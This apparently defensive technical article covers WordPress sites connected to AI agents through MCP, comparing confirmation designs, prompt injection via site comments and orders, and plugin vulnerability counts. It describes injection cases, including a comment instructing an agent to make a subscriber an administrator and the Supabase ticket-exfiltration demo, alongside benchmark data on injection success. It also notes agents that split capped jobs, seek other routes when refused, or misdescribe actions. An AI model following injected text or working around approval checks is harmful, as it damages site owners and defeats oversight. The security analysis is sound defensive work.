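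When labels written by a tool's own developer were first proposed for MCP, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let clients decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July revision of the specification, requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, according to the maintainers' post, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

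That is reasonable for a plugin the owner chose, where a label is more likely to be mistaken than dishonest. But labels don't block anything, because WordPress's code for running an ability checks the input and calls the permission callback without reading them. The labels matter only if a client or another plugin reads them and asks someone to confirm.

### Who can ask, and what they can see

The client program is the obvious place for a confirmation step. It runs on the user's side, has the tool's name and the inputs the model has chosen, and can show a dialog that the model cannot click. The MCP specification recommends that clients show those inputs and that a person always be able to refuse, but it requires neither, so a client that runs tools without confirmation still complies.

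The client has no information about the site, and it receives a request to delete post 51 as just a tool name and a number. Unless the agent fetched the post earlier in the conversation, nothing on the user's screen shows that post 51 is last month's cover story.

The MCP server can look up the post's title, author and status, and count how many posts a search would match, but it doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't detect that the editor wanted only drafts. Under the July 2026 specification, a server can pause a call and send back a question, which the client puts to the user before repeating the call with the answer. The server writes the question, so the question can name the cover story. But the answer comes through the client, and a client that runs unattended could be set up to accept everything.

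A separate plugin on the site can also ask a person for confirmation through WordPress 7.1's hooks, and it can do so on WordPress's own screens, where the agent has no part in the exchange. If the plugin uses the hook after the permission callback, it only has to ask about calls that have passed the ability's own check. But if it refuses a call there with an explanation, WordPress logs the explanation and returns a general message about missing permission, so the agent isn't told that its request is waiting for approval. The hook at the start of the process can return any message, but it runs before the permission check, so the plugin must check the caller's rights itself or its queue will fill with requests that WordPress would have refused.

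### Does approving "execute" once approve everything?

The MCP Adapter's "execute" tool runs any ability that a developer has exposed. Many clients let a user approve a tool permanently, and approving "execute" this way covers every exposed ability that the user's account may run.

WordPress' adapter guide, *Default MCP Server*, describes how the adapter handles each call. The adapter checks that the user is logged in and has the capability to read, and that the ability exists and carries the public flag. It then calls the ability's permission callback and runs the ability. These steps are the same whether the ability reads a title or deletes a page, and none involves a person. The adapter leaves confirmation to the client, which receives the same tool name for every ability.

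Cursor let users either approve a tool on every call or allow it permanently. *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, proposed a third option, approval for one conversation, so that users wouldn't have to click "Run" dozens of times in a chat. That would be a good compromise for most tools, but it would change little for "execute", because a user who approved it to read the site's title would also have approved deletions for the rest of the conversation.

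The adapter's labels also make permanent approval more tempting. The guide lists "execute" as not read-only and gives it no value for "destructive", so under MCP's defaults it counts as potentially destructive. A client that follows the defaults strictly will therefore warn users about every call, even when the agent is only reading drafts.

That approval also covers abilities added later. If a plugin update adds an ability that deletes users, a client that already allows "execute" will not prompt for confirmation before using it.

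A developer can prevent this for the actions that matter most by leaving off their public flag and listing them on a custom MCP server, where each has its own name and labels. If a plugin did this for its deletion abilities and kept the others under "execute", a user could permanently allow all the routine work and still get a dialog before each deletion. The model would have to read more tool descriptions, a small addition for five deletion tools but a considerable one for 71 abilities.

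Users of the default server have to read the dialog's details instead. Each call includes the ability's name and inputs, and if the client displays them, the user can tell a deletion from a harmless read.

### WordPress.com: the agent reports the answer

As the first section described, WordPress.com requires the agent to ask for approval before every change. PPC Land (2026) calls this requirement "built into the system at the protocol level" and concludes that the agent cannot act on its own.

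The tools reference describes a weaker arrangement, in which all changes go through one tool for writing content. After asking the user, the agent sends the request with a field called `user_confirmed`. To delete a category or tag, it must also include `confirm_permanent_delete`.

The model fills in both fields. The server can refuse a request that lacks them, but their presence doesn't prove that a person agreed. Unless WordPress.com has some further check, a model that misreads "looks good so far" as consent, or never asks, can send the same request as one that asked properly. MCP only recommends confirmation, so a guarantee would have to come from the client's own dialog. Posts, comments and categories share one writing tool, so a client that permanently allows it allows writes to all three. Reading mostly uses separate tools, so these users have less reason to grant permanent permission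 than users of "execute" do.

The fields still help because they make asking for confirmation one of the steps, and current models usually follow a sequence that a tool's description spells out. The reference also requires the agent to fetch a post's title, a comment's author and a preview of its text, or a category's name and post count before it asks. A person who reads "delete the category Interviews, 85 posts" has some basis for judging the request.

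However, the agent writes the summary and may repeat its own mistake in it. According to PPC Land, WordPress.com's support guide includes an example request to trash all posts that have been drafts for longer than a certain period. If the magazine's agent did this with the faulty search, it might ask "Shall I move these 60 old drafts to the trash?" when 48 of them were published articles. A list of titles would give the editor a better chance of catching the mistake, if the editor recognised the published ones. A count taken by the server, such as "48 published articles and 12 drafts", doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the search results.

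WordPress.com's other safeguard is to save new content as a draft by default, which keeps bad material from visitors even if nobody is paying attention. This doesn't protect against deletions, and edits to published posts go live immediately.

### WPVibe: a gate only for what cannot be undone

WPVibe, an MCP server for WordPress from the plugin company SeedProd, asks for confirmation much less often. Its founder, John Turner, told Search Engine Journal that the agent may carry out anything that can be undone without asking. Before the agent deletes a user, permanently removes a post or uninstalls a plugin, the chat shows an approval gate with the planned action and the number of items affected, and the agent doesn't proceed until the person using the chat clicks. Design work takes place in a private draft with a preview link.

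A good argument for this is that people are more likely to read prompts if they see few of them and each concerns something serious. The number of items is also the right detail to show for mistakes like the magazine's.

But the rule would not prevent that mistake. Turner counts an ordinary deletion as reversible because the post goes to the trash, so the agent could trash 60 posts without asking for confirmation. The editor could restore them within 30 days, but until somebody noticed, 48 articles would be missing from the site and every link to them would be broken.

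The rule also depends on correctly sorting reversible actions from irreversible ones. Turner's example of a reversible change is editing a post, which "keeps a revision". But WPVibe also offers to fix search titles and descriptions on every page and to edit shop products in bulk, and WordPress's revisions don't normally cover the fields where plugins store those values. Unless WPVibe keeps its own copy, these bulk changes should require confirmation.

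### Holding the call on the site

The *MCP Abilities Guard* plugin puts the confirmation step on the site itself. An administrator can allow each ability, require approval for it or block it. A call that needs approval goes into a queue in the WordPress dashboard, and the agent receives a message that nothing has changed yet and that it should not retry or try another way. The plugin's developer says the message is worded this way because agents that get only a refusal tend to look for another route.

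An administrator reviews the request on a screen that compares the current values, read from the database at that moment, with the proposed ones. If the plugin cannot work out the comparison, it shows the raw inputs and identifies them as such.

The plugin classifies an ability mainly by its behaviour when run and its code, and gives the developer's labels less weight. It accepts a "destructive" label, since a developer gains nothing by claiming that falsely, but treats "read-only" only as a hint. This is a sound way to use labels from developers, who have an interest in how their abilities are classified, and it would catch Astra's optimistic defaults and WordPress's mislabelled example.

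The plugin's directory page lists most of its limits. By default, every action runs and the setting that holds all deletions is off. The plugin cannot hold tools that other plugins offer without registering them as abilities, although it lists the ones it has seen. It can't undo a change without a paid add-on. It is also new, with one release and no reviews, so the only support for its claims about detecting hidden deletions is its developer's word.

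The arrangement suits some sites better than others. At the magazine, only the administrator can approve, so an editor's clean-up might wait until Monday. That delay is fine for deleting old drafts, but it would be unworkable for an agent that moderates comments all day, and the administrator would soon exempt the moderation ability from approval.

A plugin of this kind also has to stop the agent from approving its own requests. An application password doesn't work on the dashboard's login page, but it does work for the REST API. If the "approve" button sends its answer through the REST API, an agent with an administrator's application password could send the same answer unless the plugin rejects answers authenticated that way.

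### Approval codes, fixed lists and limits

A stronger design ties a person's approval to one exact action. It works in two calls:

1. The agent asks the server to prepare a deletion. The server runs the search, saves the resulting list of post numbers, and returns a preview with a code that works once and expires after a few minutes.
2. A person approves the preview, through a question from the server or on a page of the site. The agent then sends the code, and the server deletes exactly the saved posts and cancels the code.

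The saved list keeps the server from deleting a post that entered the results after the person looked, which could happen if the server ran the search again at the second call. The code also prevents the agent from getting approval for 12 posts and then sending a request for 60.

A confirmation code shows that a person approved the change only if the approval reaches the server by a path the model doesn't control. If the server gives the code to the model and accepts it back, the code shows only that the model received a preview. The preview can still help, since a model that reads "48 published" may notice its error, but the model is then checking its own request.

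According to its description on the MCP directory Glama, a server for managing customer contacts requires both the code and the user's approval. It asks the user before checking the code, so a refusal doesn't use the code up. If the client can't ask the user, the server rejects the change. The database layer blocks every change to contacts under a legal hold, even one that a person has approved. A similar rule would suit a CMS, where an owner might want to prevent agents from changing some pages, such as the legal notice.

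A simpler kind of code offers much less protection. Glama's *MCP-TOOL-AUTHORITY.yaml* lists one WordPress server's tools, including one that deletes many items in one call. The tool requires the input `confirm_destructive=true`, which the model supplies itself, as with WordPress.com's fields. It also requires a setting that enables writing. A person controls that setting, so it is a real barrier, but it applies to all writing at once and doesn't prevent deletions based on a wrong search.

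Numeric limits don't depend on anyone's judgement. The MCP specification requires servers to limit how often a client may call their tools, and *Agent Abilities for MCP* has an optional limit per minute. A limit on calls doesn't help if one call can delete 60 posts, so a server should count the items deleted, both per call and over time. If the only cap is 20 items per call, an agent that gets an error when it tries to delete 60 may well split the job into three calls. A cap of 20 items per day for each account would limit it to 20 that day.

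### How often people just click "yes"

Every design that asks a person for confirmation assumes that the person reads the question. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove approval fatigue, though people often take it as proof, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and an attentive user would also approve most of it. Settling the question would require knowing how many harmful requests people refuse.

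Other evidence points more directly to fatigue. A separate Anthropic analysis found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which may be the better use of their attention when they are present.

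Letting an agent act and interrupting it when needed suits writing code, where a developer can usually reverse an edit in seconds, but it suits deletions badly because the deletion has happened by the time the user interrupts. The MCP maintainers describe a similar split between developers of autonomous agents, who see confirmations as friction and rely on isolating the agent instead, and companies that want more labels and more control. They also report that about 17% of users switch on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, so some people will accept a tight limit if they can set it with one click at the start.

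Suppose the agent wrongly deletes the magazine's 48 published articles one at a time, the client asks the editor to approve each deletion, and the editor has a 10% chance each time of noticing that the article shouldn't go. The chance of noticing at least one is above 99%, but the editor will on average have approved about nine wrong deletions before then. This calculation assumes constant attention, which fatigue probably reduces with every click. If the editor permanently allows the tool after the fifth prompt, there is no chance of catching the rest.

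When one prompt covers a whole batch, the editor has only one chance to catch a mistake, so the prompt must make clear what the batch contains. A list of 60 post numbers is nearly useless, but "48 published articles and 12 drafts" would alert an editor who meant to delete only drafts.

### Sixty posts instead of twelve

The table applies each design to the magazine's faulty search. It assumes that the plugin sends deleted posts to the trash.

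| Design | What the editor sees first | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | Nothing | All 60 posts go to the trash |
| A client dialog for each post, with its number | Up to 60 nearly identical dialogs | Some published articles go before the editor notices, or all of them if the editor allows the tool permanently |
| The agent's own summary | "Move 60 old drafts to the trash?" | Depends on whether the editor expected about 12 |
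| A gate for irreversible actions only | Nothing, because the trash counts as reversible | All 60 posts go to the trash |
| A server preview with a one-time code | "48 published articles and 12 drafts" | The editor probably refuses |
| A cap of 20 deletions a day | An error, after 20 posts at most | Up to 20 posts go to the trash |

If the agent deletes all 60 posts, the editor can restore the 48 articles from the trash, but they return as drafts, so somebody has to publish them again. If the plugin skipped the trash, the magazine has to restore the site from a backup and loses any changes made since then, unless somebody extracts only the missing posts from the backup.

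Giving the agent a separate account with a custom role would protect the published articles without requiring confirmation. If the role can delete other people's drafts but not published posts, a correct permission callback will block deletion of the 48 articles and allow deletion of the 12 drafts. The agent would still make the same error, but the editor would see 48 refusals in the agent's reply. A plugin's author can get a similar result on every site by offering one tool that deletes only drafts and another that deletes published articles and always asks for confirmation.

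## Instructions hidden in site content

A stranger with no account on a site can also get posts deleted, by writing something that the site's agent will read.

Suppose the magazine's administrator asks an agent to go through the comments awaiting moderation, approve the genuine ones and delete the spam. One comment contains a request, addressed to AI assistants and written to look like a maintenance notice, to make a certain subscriber an administrator. If the model takes this for part of its job, it calls the ability that changes roles. WordPress correctly matches the application password to the administrator's account, and the permission callback correctly finds that this account may change roles.

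A permission callback receives the current user and the call's input, but the model's reason for making the call is in the conversation, which stays with the client program. Code on the site therefore can't distinguish an action the administrator wanted from one a commenter suggested, and the site's records will attribute the change to the administrator.

This is another form of the confused deputy problem. The agent is the deputy, and it uses the administrator's authority on behalf of a commenter who has none. In the newsletter attack described earlier, the server could protect itself by recording which programs each user had approved. Such a record doesn't help here, because the model receives the administrator's request and the comment as parts of one text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, that the protocol enforces no boundary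 between instructions and data, and that a model can't reliably tell them apart.

### Where strangers can write

NexterWP's *MCP Security for WordPress* names comments, forms, profiles and posts as places where outsiders' text enters a site. It also enters through shop orders and imported pages.

| Place | Who can write there | A task that leads an agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and product reviews | Often anyone, without an account | Moderating, or summarising what readers think |
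| Contact-form entries | Anyone | Sorting enquiries |
| Shop orders | Any customer, in the name, address and note fields | Preparing deliveries |
| User profiles | Any subscriber, in the display name and biography | Cleaning up old accounts |
| Drafts | Contributors, and outside writers whose text an editor pastes in | Editing |
| Imported pages and feeds | Whoever runs the other site | Moving or summarising content |

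Moderation doesn't protect the agent from instructions in comments. By default, WordPress hides a new commenter's first comment from visitors until somebody approves it, but an agent that moderates comments reads it before anyone else. Instructions in an old comment work as well as those in a new one, so a comment that a stranger leaves in March can affect an agent that the owner connects in June. Because an ability returns the stored text, the agent may also read parts of an imported page that a browser would hide from a human editor.

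### A support ticket that could read the whole database

A 2025 demonstration had the same structure. The security firm General Analysis set up a database for an imaginary support desk on Supabase, a database host whose MCP server lets developers query their databases through an agent. Pomerium, a company that sells access controls, describes the rights of the three parties involved. A customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. A support worker could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. A developer's agent, running in the code editor Cursor, connected with a key that bypasses row-level security, the database rules that limit which rows each role may see.

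A customer files a ticket containing instructions for an AI assistant. A support worker couldn't carry them out, because the support role can't open the private tables. When a developer later asks Cursor to show the latest ticket, the agent follows the instructions, copying secrets from a private table into the ticket, where the customer can read them.

The row-level security worked as designed. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the case as a scenario that General Analysis built on a default setup, and nobody broke into a real customer's database.

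Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the case to illustrate what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text that may be malicious, and a way to send data out. Supabase's MCP server alone supplied all three, and a WordPress plugin can too. If the magazine's agent can read drafts, read comments and reply to comments, a stranger's comment may cause it to post an embargoed story as a public reply, even if it has no tools for deleting anything or changing roles.

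### The evidence from websites

Well-documented attacks of this kind on live CMS sites are hard to find, even in 2026. This is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because a site's records would show such an attack as ordinary administrator activity.

On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, a coding agent, set up an AI to sort the problem reports that anyone can file on the project's GitHub page. A researcher reportedly warned them privately of a security problem on 1 January, and they removed the AI sorting on 9 February, the day the problem became public. VictorStack AI's blog post *Clinejection Incident Analysis and Release-Pipeline Hardening for WordPress/Drupal Agent Teams* (2026), which gives these dates, describes a chain of failures that combined prompt injection with weak boundaries in the automated build system and badly handled credentials. Plugin developers who use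 agents this way expose every site that installs their updates to the same risk.

The closest research on CMS plugins concerns chatbots that answer visitors' questions. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins, seven of them made for WordPress, which they found on more than 10,000 websites. Fifteen could collect a site's own pages as background material for the chatbot, but none of these separated the owner's text from customers' reviews and comments. About 13% of the randomly chosen online shops they checked by hand had already exposed their chatbot to text from third parties.

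Most of these chatbots have far less power than an agent that can edit the site, but where their plugins put outside text matters for agents too. Developers of commercial models train them to give most weight to the application's own instructions, less to the user's messages, and little to the results of tools. Many of the plugins inserted scraped text at a higher rank than tool results. In the experiments, injected text then triggered unauthorised tasks in 25–100% of cases, compared with 0–25% when the plugin kept the ranks separate.

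When an agent calls an ability through the MCP Adapter, the output reaches the model as a tool result, which has a low rank. A plugin that uses WordPress's AI Client may not have this advantage. If its developer builds a request by pasting 20 comments below "Summarise these comments", the model receives the comments as part of the user's message.

### How often models follow injected instructions

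*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public test on a platform belonging to the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of the material that an agent was working through, such as an email or a file. The attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, not mention it in its reply. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

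Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include attempts that participants abandoned without submitting for judging. Across all models, the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

The attackers could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger. The organisers therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because a real attacker would first have to find out details such as the tools' names. This caveat matters less for WordPress, because anyone can download a free plugin and read the names of its abilities, and the adapter's three general tools have the same names on every site.

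Gray Swan has since collected successful attacks into a benchmark that AI companies use to test new models. In July 2026, Schneier (2026) quoted Anthropic's results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts for 1,810 of these attacks on GPT-6 Astra.

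Both companies' figures show fast progress, but they can't be used to rank the models precisely. OpenAI reported 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, seven points above Anthropic's figure for the same model, so the two tests probably used different attacks or settings.

A fixed set of attacks also can't adapt to the model being tested. OpenAI compared human testers with GPT-Red, a model trained to write attacks, against GPT-5.1 in a copy of Dziemian's competition. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so this figure is weaker evidence of how well Astra would resist an attacker with other methods.

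Results also vary with the kind of task. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The Decoder reports that five months later, Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

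*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide for the many site owners who will connect a cheaper or older model. It tested 19 models, many of them small or superseded, on 40 long command-line tasks, with 56 kinds of malicious instruction planted in files, settings and program output. On average, 19.6% of the attacks worked. The rate was 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, and no model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time. Attacks on GPT-5 worked 26.3% of the time, but it finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so its user would usually have had little reason to suspect an attack.

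These rates come from one simple test program. When the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in the commercial programs Claude Code and Codex, 102 worked.

None of these tests used a CMS. But an attacker can post one comment on thousands of sites at almost no cost. If 10,000 sites had agents that read the comment, and each followed it 0.2% of the time, the attacker would succeed on about 20 of them.

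### Should the site do anything about it?

In July 2026, the WordPress core team proposed three abilities that read settings, content and users. They would return stored data unchanged, leaving protection to the agents and models that receive it.

A good reason to return the text unaltered is that agents write text back. An agent asked to correct one paragraph may read a whole article, change the paragraph and save the result. If the ability had removed suspicious sentences or wrapped the text in warnings, the agent could save those alterations into the article. The magazine might also publish an article about prompt injection, and a filter would remove its examples.

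Filters don't work very well either. Nguyen and colleagues tested two guard models, which screen text for harmful content, on attacks chosen because they usually succeeded. The success rate fell from 58.2% to about 44%. Shen and colleagues also recommend that the program running the model keep outside text isolated from instructions.

The comparison with an older danger, cross-site scripting, is less favourable to the core team. In this attack, a commenter tries to include code that runs in an administrator's browser, where it also uses the administrator's rights. WordPress strips such code from what ordinary users write instead of relying on the browser to block it, and allows it only from trusted roles. The parallel is imperfect, because a filter can recognise code by its form and an instruction in English has no fixed form. But the rule depends on who wrote the text, which only the site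 can check, because the client program receives just the words.

WordPress could return the author's role in a separate field next to each piece of content, without changing any text. The core team is right not to filter, but by ruling the subject out of scope it also passes over this easier step.

The decision is easier to defend for the three proposed abilities than for those meant to follow. Administrators write the settings and staff write most posts, although subscribers write their own profiles. WordPress also plans abilities for comments, and others that publish posts or move them to the trash. The proposal promises extra guardrails for higher-risk operations but does not describe them. Once both kinds exist, an agent on a standard installation could read text written by strangers and act on any instructions in it.

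### Limiting what injected text can do

A site owner can reduce the danger by having the agent read comments in one session, with no tools that change anything, and edit posts in another, with no access to comments. A hostile comment then cannot make the agent change the site, though the agent could still leak what it reads if the client program also gives it email or web access.

The separation fails if free text passes from the first session to the second. For example, if the administrator pastes the first agent's summary of the comments into the second session, the summary may include the instruction. WordPress's roles don't help much, because an editor account that can read held comments can also approve and delete them, so the owner has to separate the agents by limiting which tools each one can call.

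Removing tools is the simplest defence and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. An agent that moderates comments doesn't need tools for changing roles, editing settings or installing plugins, and a dedicated account without those rights blocks these actions even if a tool is left enabled by mistake. Plugins such as *Agent Abilities for MCP* let the owner list the permitted abilities. According to its directory page, the list governs only calls to the plugin's own endpoint, while an application password also works on the rest of the site's REST API. An agent that can run commands on the user's computer could therefore read the password from the settings file and bypass the list. Using an OAuth token from the plugin instead prevents this, because the token works only at that endpoint.

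Requiring approval for consequential actions helps if something outside the model enforces it. OpenAI tested a weaker version, a written policy on when the model should stop and ask, in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous requests. Unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate of leaking data didn't improve. A model misled by a comment may also give the user a false description of the action that needs approval. Participants in Dziemian's competition had to hide the harmful action from the user, and they succeeded thousands of times. The person approving an action therefore needs a description generated by the site rather than by the model.

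Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would also fail to stop the draft from leaking. The owner can quickly delete a public reply, but people who have read it will still know what it said. An agent that reads strangers' text should also need approval for anything that publishes or sends information.

Marking untrusted text makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't stop them all. On the same difficult subset, Nguyen and colleagues labelled everything the agent read with its source, and the attack success rate fell by 32.5 points to 25.7%. Explicit instructions to ignore injected commands lowered it to 14.3%. Paraphrasing the text first was unreliable and made two of the five models more vulnerable. Some models also did their ordinary work worse under these defences. Gemma 3 12B's task completion fell by about 17 points with the instructions and 18 with the labels. The subset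 was unusually hard, so the reductions don't carry over to everyday use. Kaya and colleagues found that strict instructions stopped visitors from giving a chatbot unrelated tasks but did little against attacks on its tools.

The defences combine fairly easily for the magazine's comments. The agent reads the held comments with no access to other tools and returns only each comment's number and a label: approve, spam or unsure. Ordinary code in the plugin checks the answer's format, applies the labels and leaves the unsure comments for a person. A hostile comment could still get itself approved or have other readers' comments marked as spam, but an editor can reverse both from the comments screen.

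## How common these flaws are

Nobody seems to have counted the live websites where a stranger's text misled an agent, but researchers have counted flaws in the software that agents connect to. Most of these counts cover all kinds of MCP servers, including database connectors and tools that run on a developer's laptop. The best evidence on CMS plugins comes from the public databases of WordPress vulnerabilities.

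### What "380 of 414 servers" means

Padilla, an independent security researcher, looked for MCP servers on the public internet and tested the ones he could reach (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). He collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of website certificates, code-sharing sites, directories of MCP servers and search engines for internet-connected machines. In four rounds between 15 and 24 July 2026, his program sent each candidate the opening message of an MCP connection. If the reply gave a protocol version and a list of capabilities, he counted the address as a server. He found 640 servers and ran his full set of tests on 414 of them.

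Padilla reports an authentication weakness in 380 of the 414, and also reports that 91.8% of them lacked OAuth. Since 380 is 91.8% of 414, the weakness is almost certainly the lack of OAuth.

That definition is broad. A server that demands a long random key would count as weak, and so would a WordPress site that uses the official MCP Adapter with application passwords. Some of the static tokens Padilla found were predictable or empty, but he doesn't give their share. A more useful figure comes from his third round, in which 106 of the 464 servers he confirmed (23%) let a stranger call tools without a credential.

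The way Padilla chose servers also pushes the 91.8% figure up. His program skipped the full tests for any server that answered the opening message with an authentication error. A server that requires OAuth should refuse that first call, so the servers that followed the MCP specification most closely were the most likely to be excluded. Padilla acknowledges that the excluded servers may differ from the tested ones and that he can't estimate by how much.

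Not all of the 106 open servers are mistakes. A server that searches a library's published documentation, for example, doesn't need a login. It is harder to justify the 687 tools, across the 640 servers, that offered to run commands on the host machine without requiring a credential. Padilla identified these tools mainly from their names, descriptions and inputs, so a few may be sandboxes that their developers meant to be public.

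He confirmed 68 flaws by hand and reported them to the developers. If each flaw was on a different server, about one server in six had a confirmed flaw.

These figures are a poor guide to WordPress. A WordPress site's MCP endpoint is at a path under an ordinary domain name, so few of Padilla's sources would lead to it. Many of the servers he found were probably experiments, since 193 of the 464 were gone three days later. Padilla attributes the missing logins to MCP's origins in programs that run on the user's own machine, where the operating system keeps other people out. The standard tools for building a server don't require developers to add a login before putting it online. A WordPress plugin has an advantage because WordPress already has accounts and passwords.

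*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) looked for nine kinds of flaw in 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one in every server. The researchers stopped once they had confirmed the conditions for an attack and did not take over any real accounts, so the result doesn't mean that an attacker could have compromised all 119. It does suggest that the OAuth flaws in MountDev's plugin and AI Engine are not unusual.

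### Published flaws and code scans

Two other studies rank the faults differently. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the CVE database for MCP flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. The search returned 119 records, most of them irrelevant because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in fields such as chip packaging. Of the 24 left after filtering, 18 involved software that failed to check its input, for example by passing an agent's text to a command line where an attacker could add commands. Only four involved poor access control.

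In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 222 Python MCP servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars, and found at least one weakness in 191. Missing authorisation was the most common, accounting for 30.4% of the 15,962 findings and appearing in 154 servers. Missing authentication accounted for 15.3%, and SQL injection, the most common input fault, for 6.7%.

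Much of the disagreement comes from what each method counts. Suppose a server offers 20 tools, has no login, and passes one tool's input straight to the command line. Live testing would count the server once for weak authentication and once for command injection. A code scanner might record 20 missing permission checks, one per tool, and one command injection. The CVE database would probably list only the command injection, because the developer can call the missing login a design choice.

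Each method also misses real flaws or reports false ones. Kumar and colleagues had an AI model draft many of their search queries, then refined the queries until they ran without errors and behaved consistently. This doesn't establish that every match was a real flaw. Many of the servers they scanned may also run only on one user's machine, where a missing permission check does little harm.

A flaw gets a CVE only if somebody looks for it, reports it and has the report accepted, so CVE records favour dramatic flaws. Of the 24 flaws that He and colleagues studied, 21 were of high or critical severity. Their four access-control cases don't include the 2025 flaw that let subscribers use AI Engine's tools, although the flaw's public description mentions MCP.

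The code scan's ranking most closely matches what has gone wrong in CMS plugins. A missing permission check matters more on a website, where many users have different rights, than in a tool for managing code on a laptop, which usually has one user who may do everything.

### Eleven flaws in WordPress agent plugins

The WordPress vulnerability databases kept by Wordfence, Patchstack and WPScan together list at least 11 separate flaws, published from 2025 to early December 2026, in the parts of plugins that offer tools to agents (the MCP endpoint, its tokens or the tools themselves). "Not stated" in the table means the flaw's published description doesn't give the detail.

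| Flaw | Plugin and installations | Published | Account the attacker needs | Fault | Depends on a non-default setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5071 | AI Engine, over 100,000 | 18 June 2025 | Subscriber | Access control: endpoint admits any logged-in user | Yes, the MCP module |
| CVE-2025-6238 | AI Engine, over 100,000 | 2025 | None, but a real user must take part | Redirect: return address unchecked | Not stated |
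| CVE-2025-11749 | AI Engine, over 100,000 | 4 November 2025 | None | Leak: token in a public index | Yes, No-Auth URL |
| CVE-2026-8719 | AI Engine, over 100,000 | 16 May 2026 | Subscriber | Access control: no check on the token user's rights | Not stated |
| CVE-2026-10750 | Royal MCP, about 3,000 | 10 June 2026 | Subscriber | Access control: most tools skip capability checks | No, agent access is the plugin's purpose |
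| CVE-2026-40775 | Royal MCP, about 3,000 | 15 June 2026 | None | Access control: endpoint admits strangers | No, agent access is the plugin's purpose |
| CVE-2026-9810 | AI Copilot, not stated | 26 June 2026 | None | Access control: every token counts as an administrator's | Not stated |
| CVE-2026-15015 | MountDev AI MCP Connector, not stated | 22 July 2026 | None | Access control: approval without a login | Not stated |
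| CVE-2026-15988 | AI Engine, over 100,000 | 31 July 2026 | None, but an administrator must click a link | Request forgery in the approval step | Not stated |
| CVE-2026-75796 | AI Engine, over 100,000 | 19 August 2026 | Administrator of one site in a network | Access control: no check on which account a tool edits | Yes, several sites in one installation |
| CVE-2026-110732 | AI Engine, over 100,000 | 29 October 2026 | None | Access control: missing authorisation at program registration | Not stated |

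Eight of the 11 flaws are access-control faults. The other three are a leaked token, an unchecked return address and a forged request. AI Engine accounts for seven rows, so the table is largely one plugin's history.

The table treats two Royal MCP identifiers, CVE-2026-54842 and CVE-2026-10750, as one flaw because they have the same affected versions, score and fix, though different people found them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54842* (2026) describes the flaw as missing authorisation in versions up to 1.4.25. AI Copilot is easy to count twice because WPScan's *AI Chatbot & Workflow Automation by AIWU < 1.5.4* (2026) lists it under a quite different name.

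The table excludes flaws in other parts of the same kinds of product. For example, Sucuri's *Vulnerability & Patch Roundup* (2026) lists a flaw in AI Agent by SiteGround that let contributors upload media without authorization, but through an ordinary REST endpoint. The table also omits five AI Engine entries from October 2026 whose titles describe the flaw only as "Missing Authorization". Some of them may belong in the table.

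### Are agent plugins worse than other plugins?

Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) breaks down 2,738 flaws that the company added to its database in the first quarter of 2026. None of the 11 falls in that quarter.

| Type of flaw | Number | Share of all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authorisation | 753 | 27.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 736 | 26.9% |
| PHP file inclusion | 349 | 12.7% |
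| SQL injection | 147 | 5.4% |
| Missing check on the specific object | 77 | 2.8% |

Missing authorisation was the most common flaw in WordPress plugins generally. It accounted for 190 of the 598 flaws (32%) that Wordfence (2026) counted in the three weeks to 4 January 2026.

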